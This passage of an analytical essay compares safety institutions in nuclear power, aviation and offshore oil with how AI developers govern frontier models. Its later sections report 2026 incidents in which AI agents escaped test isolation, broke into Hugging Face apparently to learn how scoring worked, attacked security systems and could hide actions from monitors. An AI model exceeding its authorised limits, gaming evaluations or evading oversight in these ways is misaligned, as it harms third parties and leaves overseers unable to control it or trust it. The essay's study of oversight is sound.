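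Researchers have also proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. They hope this would let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, because the truth may be easier to defend than a falsehood. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a debater could exploit human bias. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, and rewrote one side's arguments to use anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or sheer length. Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

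The rewriting moved judges towards the side that used these tactics by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The tactics could help the side accusing an innocent person as well as the side accusing the culprit. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect alone, so the experiment doesn't show which ones work.

Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of such tactics may be smaller than they found. But a developer who rewarded AI debaters for winning would also select for arguments that sway judges, true or not.

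## Which institutions have reduced accidents in dangerous industries?

Better judgement does little to prevent accidents when people understand a danger but gain by ignoring it. Institutional remedies change who makes decisions, what evidence they use and what obligations they have. Dangerous industries have tried several, usually after a disaster, which makes the results hard to judge. Because disasters are rare, the years after one tend to look safer whether or not a new rule works. Governments also tend to impose a rule on a whole industry at once, which leaves no similar companies without the rule for comparison.

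### Licensing and regulatory capture

Under a licensing system, nobody may run a plant or sell a drug until a public body has approved it. The body can also inspect the licence holder and withdraw the licence. Licensing takes the decision away from a company that would keep the profits but bear only part of the harm.

The best-known success comes from medicine. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its maker had not shown that it was safe. Companies sold it in dozens of other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. The United States had 17 known cases, even though the company had given samples to American doctors. One good refusal does not show how well licensing works on average, and a regulator that can refuse approval can also keep useful drugs from patients.

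A regulator adds protection only if it does its own checks. If a company misses 20% of serious faults and an independent regulator misses 40% of those, 8% get through. If the regulator accepts the company's analysis, 20% get through, and the licence falsely reassures the public. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, as the World Socialist Web Site (2012) notes in its account of the parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry's ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. They concluded that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had captured NISA. TEPCO and NISA both knew that a tsunami could flood the backup power supply, but neither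 acted. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) quotes the inquiry's accusation that they deliberately postponed safety measures or put their own organisations first.

The inquiry also called the causes foreseeable. Such judgements are prone to hindsight bias, but TEPCO's own engineers had calculated the danger in 2008, so this part of the charge does not depend on hindsight. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four separate investigations, whose sponsors expected one another's results to be biased. The investigators still identified largely the same problems, including weak oversight, although TEPCO's own report differed on some points. Their agreement is stronger evidence because the sponsors distrusted one another.

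In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a regulator outside the ministry. In November 2024 the new regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The United States had separated promotion from regulation in 1975, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but complaints about regulation continued. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who thought in 1987 that the commission had yielded to industry pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) pointed to evidence that many NRC staff distrusted their managers, and such distrust makes people less willing to report problems. Both groups are critics of the NRC, so their accounts are not neutral.

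### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. The operators at Three Mile Island did not learn of this mistake, and they repeated it 18 months later with far worse results.

American utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. A full review team has 18 to 25 members, including staff from other utilities, and watches operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the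 results to the company's chief executive.

INPO's ratings affect what utilities pay for insurance, and it passes its reports to the insurer that the utilities jointly own. If a utility does not respond, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private reviews. The utilities have reason to cooperate because an accident at one plant could turn the public and Congress against them all.

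That pressure does not always work without a regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, before the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the plant owner's board, and the company's two top executives left within months. Joseph Rees describes the case in his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

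One year after the Three Mile Island accident, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 they ran more than 90% of the time, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) now reports a median above 93% on a similar measure. These figures measure output, which a plant can raise by postponing repairs. But INPO also reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much less common and safety systems more reliable. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years at record lows.

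INPO deserves only part of the credit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself says the utilities deserve most of it. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, also credits the NRC and its greater use of risk estimates. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers raised plants' output by about 10%. In 2014 Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety had suffered at plants sold in the process, which suggests that output and safety can improve together.

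One INPO programme is slightly more informative than the overall trend. Failures of plants' main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began special visits in 2004, stopped them once performance improved, and resumed its monitoring in 2016 after new problems appeared. We would expect this pattern if the visits helped, but the new problems could also have come from the generators ageing.

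The worst lapse was at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about one centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years despite INPO's reviews and the NRC's inspections. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the commission had let the plant delay an inspection largely to spare its owner the expense. INPO began inspecting plants for this kind of damage in 2003. It still keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings are too generous.

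### Reporting near misses

In aviation, too, a warning failed to reach people who needed it. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction on the way to Washington's Dulles airport and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

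The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send their reports to NASA, where analysts remove the names, look for patterns and issue warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

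In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) calls this balance a "just culture", in which people answer for what they do but do not have to hide honest mistakes. A just culture addresses the volunteer's dilemma from section 4, where five engineers who noticed a danger would all stay silent about 6% of the time. If protection reduced the personal harm from reporting by 90%, that would fall to about 0.3%.

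Reports of near misses also help make up for the lack of feedback about rare disasters. If a faulty procedure would cause a crash once in 20 years, and causes 1,000 near misses for every crash, it produces about one near miss a week. But the number of reports doesn't measure how often near misses happen, because it would double if people reported one incident in five instead of one in ten, even if flying were no more dangerous.

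Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Reporting probably contributed, because it exposed confusing charts and procedures that airlines and regulators could correct. Better engines, simulators and instruments that warn of nearby ground or aircraft also contributed. No study has isolated the effect of reporting.

A reporting system can warn of danger, but someone with authority still has to act on the warning. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that in just over three years before the collision, helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile of each other, and less than 400 feet apart vertically, 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200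 feet apart vertically. The FAA had this information but had not moved the helicopter route.

### Making the operator prove safety

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump after maintenance. Fuel leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. British rules for offshore platforms had consisted largely of detailed requirements. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp explain in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that these requirements encouraged companies to comply with the rules instead of looking for dangers on their own platforms.

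A public inquiry recommended safety cases, and new regulations required them from 1992. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and explain how it will manage and audit them. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, which knows the platform best. In *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, the official Jon Hudson explained that after November 1995, operating without a case approved by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, would be a crime.

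Oil and gas leaks can lead to fires or explosions. Acheampong and colleagues examined leaks from British platforms between 1995 and 2011 and found a significant decline after allowing for factors such as the platforms' age, type and location. Energy Voice reports that the decline averaged 3.2% a year, which would amount to about 40% over 16 years. Progress was uneven. The regulator aimed to cut serious leaks from 113 in 2001–02 to 60 by 2007–08, but HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* noted that serious leaks had recently increased.

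The data began three years after the new regulations, so they cannot show whether leaks fell faster than before. Britain had also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the HSE. Even if the reforms as a whole worked, the improvement might have come from the more independent regulator, the safety cases or better equipment.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins research safety cases professionally, but in *Safety Cases* they call the evidence for the method's value poor. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and it is hard to build the same plant twice to compare two methods. They think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as strict technical standards, since the same money could fund either.

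A serious objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them set out to argue that a system is safe. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

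The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to prepare and cost over £400,000, according to extracts from the official inquiry in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced it to the manufacturer. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a "paperwork and ‘tickbox’ exercise" (quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s too, and people had come to accept the leaks, as NASA's engineers accepted damaged O-rings.

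Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short enough to read and rename them "risk cases" so that their authors would start by looking for dangers. He also wanted the organisation that runs a system to write its own, because an outside contractor may lack the operators' knowledge and the operators may never read what the contractor writes. These suggestions resemble the technique of considering the opposite, which has some experimental support, but no one has tested whether shorter, renamed safety cases prevent more accidents.

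### Making companies pay

Liability gives companies a financial reason to take care without requiring a regulator to specify how. It can work well when accidents are common. In 1989 the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that American workplace deaths would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation insurance, which tends to cost companies more if they injure more people.

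Ordinary insurance works less well for nuclear accidents because they are so rare and expensive. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The act limits companies' total liability and requires them to provide funds for victims, who do not have to prove negligence after a serious accident. In 2005 Congress extended the act through 2025 and asked for a review of whether to keep it, according to the NRC's resulting report. In 2024 Congress extended it again, until 2065.

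Each US nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. Together, the insurance and these contributions provide about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for any further damage.

Suppose an accident would cost $200 billion, roughly what Fukushima cost, and a plant could reduce the yearly chance of one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The table shows how much that improvement would be worth each year.

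| Whose losses count | Loss in an accident | Yearly value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's insurer and its own share of the pool | $0.66 billion | $33,000 |
| The whole American nuclear industry | $16 billion | $800,000 |
| Everyone | $200 billion | $10 million |

A precaution that cost $1 million a year would be an excellent investment for society, but liability alone would not persuade the company to buy it. The company would also lose its reactor in an accident, so the precaution is worth another $50,000 a year to it for every billion dollars the reactor is worth. At Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost around $1 billion. The prospect of losing the plant may therefore be a stronger incentive than liability.

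The pool also gives companies a reason to watch one another. The nuclear advocate Jack Devanney argues that the utilities founded INPO because they realised after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. His account is plausible, though INPO also credits its founding to the presidential commission on the accident, and the utilities had reason to fear stricter laws as well.

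Removing the liability cap would not make companies pay for all the damage from an accident. Japanese law put no limit on TEPCO's liability, but the company could not afford the damage from Fukushima, and the state took control of it in 2012. Requiring companies to carry more insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk well enough to charge safer plants less.

Making nuclear companies pay for all the harm they might cause could also make people less safe if their competitors pay for little of the harm they cause themselves. Investors might build coal plants instead, which are deadlier. The effect might be small, since the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap on nuclear companies' liability was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor.

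### Are some accidents inevitable?

Perrow (section 5) doubted that any of these remedies could make certain technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system will eventually have a major accident if it is both complex, meaning that one part can affect many others in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before people can intervene. A nuclear reactor has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely harms another immediately.

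The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody could test every combination. If each pair had a one in a million chance per year of interacting in a way that caused a disaster, the total risk would be about 0.5% a year. Adding ten safety devices would create another 1,045 pairs. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, which damaged some of the fuel.

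Perrow also thought managers faced a dilemma, which Nathaniel Cooke describes in a guide to disaster research. The people closest to a fault in a complex system need the freedom to deal with it, because their superiors may not understand it. But a tightly coupled system needs someone at the centre to coordinate a fast response. Perrow believed an organisation could not combine this freedom with central control and do both well. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought air travel was worth keeping and improving.

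In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, took a more hopeful view. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff at these organisations trained constantly, treated small errors as warnings and deferred to whoever knew most about a problem. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing if the deck looks unsafe. The researchers thought that organisations could escape Perrow's dilemma by changing who was in charge as conditions changed.

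| Comparison | Perrow's prediction | High-reliability prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two plants of the same design, one much better run | Both remain open to accidents that nobody foresaw | The better-run plant has far fewer accidents |
| Two equally well-run plants, one much simpler | The simpler plant has fewer accidents | Good management makes up for much of the difference |
| A plant adds a backup system | The backup may cause new failures | The backup helps if staff maintain it well |

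### Can the record decide?

Management made a large difference to how two nuclear plants with similar technology, Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa, withstood the same earthquake and tsunami. Onagawa was nearer to the earthquake, also used boiling-water reactors and faced waves of about 13 metres. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea after an engineer insisted on allowing for ancient tsunamis, and its reactors shut down safely. The comparison is not exact, because Onagawa also had some luck in keeping one connection to the grid.

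This does not refute Perrow's theory. He distinguished normal accidents, caused by unexpected interactions, from accidents caused by plain failures of equipment or management, and he accepted that the second kind was more common. Neither Fukushima nor the loss of the Nimrod was a normal accident by that standard, because people could have foreseen and prevented both. Three Mile Island fits his theory better, although it was not a complete surprise after the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

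The second comparison, of American oil refineries, supports Perrow. In 2001 Frederick Wolf found that the more complex refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. But this may be simply because they have more pipes that can leak, not because their parts interact in unexpected ways.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He first thought that the military's long record without an accidental nuclear war supported the optimists, but then found a series of near misses in the archives. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. A wiring fault set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off with nuclear-armed missiles.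 An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained these events better. Someone who disagrees can reply that people caught each mistake in time, as they would in a reliable organisation. Both readings fit the record because the disaster never happened, and the record doesn't show how many more such mistakes the system could have survived.

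Accident counts do little more to settle whether design or management makes reactors safer. No reactor has melted down in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima. The chance of this would have been about 20% at the earlier worldwide meltdown rate, and 85% if reactors had become ten times safer. This is modest evidence that safety has improved, but Perrow could attribute the improvement to simpler designs, and La Porte's group could attribute it to better management.

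Cooke notes that critics complain Perrow's theory is vague and hard to test. The rival theory has a similar weakness, because someone can call an organisation highly reliable until it has a disaster, then decide that it never was. A fair test would have independent experts rate the complexity, coupling and management of many plants, then compare the ratings with later accidents. Leaks and emergency shutdowns happen often enough for such a test, but the test would not directly show what causes the rarest accidents.

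When deciding whether to proceed, how soon to expect an accident matters more than whether one is inevitable. A yearly risk of one in a million makes an accident almost certain in the very long run, but the chance of one within a century is only 0.01%. At a yearly risk of one in 100, the chance within a century is 63%. Neither Perrow's theory nor research on high-reliability organisations provides an estimate of a given system's yearly risk.

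## How do AI developers and governments decide today?

AI developers have no reliable estimate of the yearly risk from their systems either. Instead, the leading companies test whether a new model can do something dangerous and promise stronger precautions if it can. They write these rules themselves, and their executives usually make the final decision.

### How a frontier safety framework works

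A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies issued one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The best-known frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified precaution if a given danger sign appears.

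OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

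When a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. It may recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so.

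The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers and named decision-makers. But he thinks companies resist more precise commitments because these would reduce their freedom to respond to competitors. Badly set triggers can also cause false alarms, which create pressure to relax the standard, or miss dangers, which lets harm build up unnoticed.

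Mengesha mainly criticizes the frameworks for concentrating on preventing accidents and hardly covering what companies and governments should do together after one. He proposes a public registry in which they would all file their if-then plans for a set of imagined emergencies. A company that failed to act on its own plan could lose a bond, though nobody has tried such a scheme for AI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

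Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

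Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. This is the kind of race described in section 4. A pause by one company could make everyone less safe. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and two careless rivals add 2 points each. If the careful developer stops, the total falls from 4.5 points to 4. But if taking its customers and staff raises each rival's contribution above 2.25 points, the total will be higher than before the pause. Nobody has measured whether a real pause would have this effect.

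In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. An if-then commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep, and a promise to pause that lapses when rivals are close gives little protection in a race. Still, outsiders are better off knowing that Anthropic won't pause than relying on a promise it would not have kept.

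The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February, contains a safety roadmap, requirements for risk reports and rules for external review. These commitments make it easier to see what risks Anthropic is taking, but publishing a report is a much weaker obligation than stopping work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then, without being instructed to, broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

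The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken part. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI said in its technical report that it discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the two kinds of work it considered most dangerous: its staff's use of the latest models and its largest training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this left out some training and testing in which models could use tools. The company's if-then commitment did not require safeguards for this work, because it required them during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet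 put any model in that category.

OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for the experiment. It later tested the safeguards it had already been using on its released models and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If that is right, testing a model for dangerous abilities can be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model.

### Pausing work and releasing Astra

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company says this work caused great expense and delay, and that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

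A second warning came from tests of an unreleased model, later named GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the July attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, more than three weeks before it was sure. Waiting for proof would have left the model less protected during those weeks.

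On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical. The model had scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but some answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found Astra could combine previously unknown flaws to break into a well-protected browser and operating system.

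The same announcement said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses software that detects misuse and monitors high-risk users more closely.

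OpenAI built another test to find out whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July. The models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the British government's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, without OpenAI's software for blocking cyberattacks. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra may not have attempted more attacks than Sol, since a more capable model succeeds more often when it tries, but its good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not extend to every situation.

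OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced cyberattack requests. A small group of testers got fuller access, which OpenAI planned to extend to more people who defend computer systems. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including this kind of defence.

### A second escape and a shelved model

On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which it had held back after the first pause. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In August the company had said it was designing its controls so that a model could not reach the internet by breaking only one of them.

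During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than saying they can't escape. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

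The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one.

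OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

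| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it decided | Had it promised this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had attacked another company | To stop some research and pause training for two weeks | Not under the Critical rule, which did not yet apply |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | To monitor all Astra's use of tools | In outline, since Critical models need safeguards during development |
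| 28 August | It had new security requirements in place | To restart its largest training run | It had promised sufficient safeguards but judged them itself |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | To release it with restricted access | It had promised sufficient safeguards but judged them itself |
| 20 September | A model in training had reached the internet | To stop training and testing for 11 days | Only if that model counted as Critical |
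| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet its safety standards | To shelve the October release | Yes, if the model had reached High |

Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions. The announcements of 18 August and 1 September don't include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or show whether the leadership followed them. This information would be some of the best evidence of how the process works under pressure.

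### Misjudgement, incentive or reasonable choice?

OpenAI overestimated its safeguards. In July, it relied on isolation to contain the models, and it now says that it should not rely on isolation alone. It restarted its largest run in August after strengthening its controls, and a model got past them within four weeks. Outside reviewers also found flaws in its monitoring. In each case OpenAI was not cautious enough, as we would expect if it were overconfident. However, the public learns about safeguards that fail and rarely about those that are stricter than necessary, so the known errors would mostly show too little caution even if OpenAI had erred equally in both directions.

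California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before, and points out that the company had warned about cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade.

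Hindsight bias may have influenced this judgement, and a general warning about AI cyberattacks does not mean that OpenAI could have foreseen this one. Evidence that staff had noticed earlier escapes would be much stronger. If they saw models escape and carried on, OpenAI would have repeated NASA's mistake with the O-rings.

California's complaint against OpenAI says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran. With 80 failures, the failure rate would be 8% if it ran 1,000 tests, but less than one in 100,000 if it ran 10 million. The number might also rise because OpenAI started looking harder for failures. The attorney general says the company refused to provide detailed information about all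 the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. There is some support for this, since Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. If companies with different cultures have similar accidents, OpenAI's culture may not be the main cause. But the companies may all face the same commercial pressure, and they may all have taken too little care.

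OpenAI had an incentive to take too little care, because monitoring every test is expensive and most of the benefit goes to others. The criterion from section 4 is whether the company would have chosen differently if it had known the true odds. OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring after the attack revealed the danger, which suggests that it had misjudged the odds. But the attack also gave it a stronger incentive to be careful, because a second one would have done more damage to its reputation and its position in court. Since its beliefs and incentives changed at the same time, outsiders can't tell whether misjudged odds or weak incentives caused the earlier lack of monitoring.

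Anthropic's case is clearer, because the company gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise. Its executives may have judged the danger correctly and still decided that stopping alone would put the company at too great a disadvantage.

Some of OpenAI's choices look reasonable given what it knew. The September pause kept its options open, and the company used the time to find and repair flaws before continuing. Restricting Astra's most dangerous abilities while giving some defenders access was a sensible compromise, since the same model can help people repair software or attack it. Holding a model back can also hurt defenders if attackers will soon have similar tools from elsewhere, because defenders lose time to prepare. Without the test results, it is impossible to judge whether GPT-6.1 Astra was too dangerous to release.

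Speed makes misjudgement more likely. OpenAI declared Astra safe enough to release 25 days after suspecting that it was Critical, and began the release two days later. In September it argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case, like those used in other dangerous industries, as an aspiration.

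Such a document is of little use if the people who approve it don't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents make this lack of understanding more likely. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument for safety, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they do not understand. The researchers have devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

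### Letting outsiders in

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a trial from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

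Two people found serious flaws in three weeks, which is good evidence that outside inspection is useful. But the public learned little about what they found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI remove sensitive information, which they could not independently reveal.

In September, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire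 will study what happens inside models during training.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Zvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

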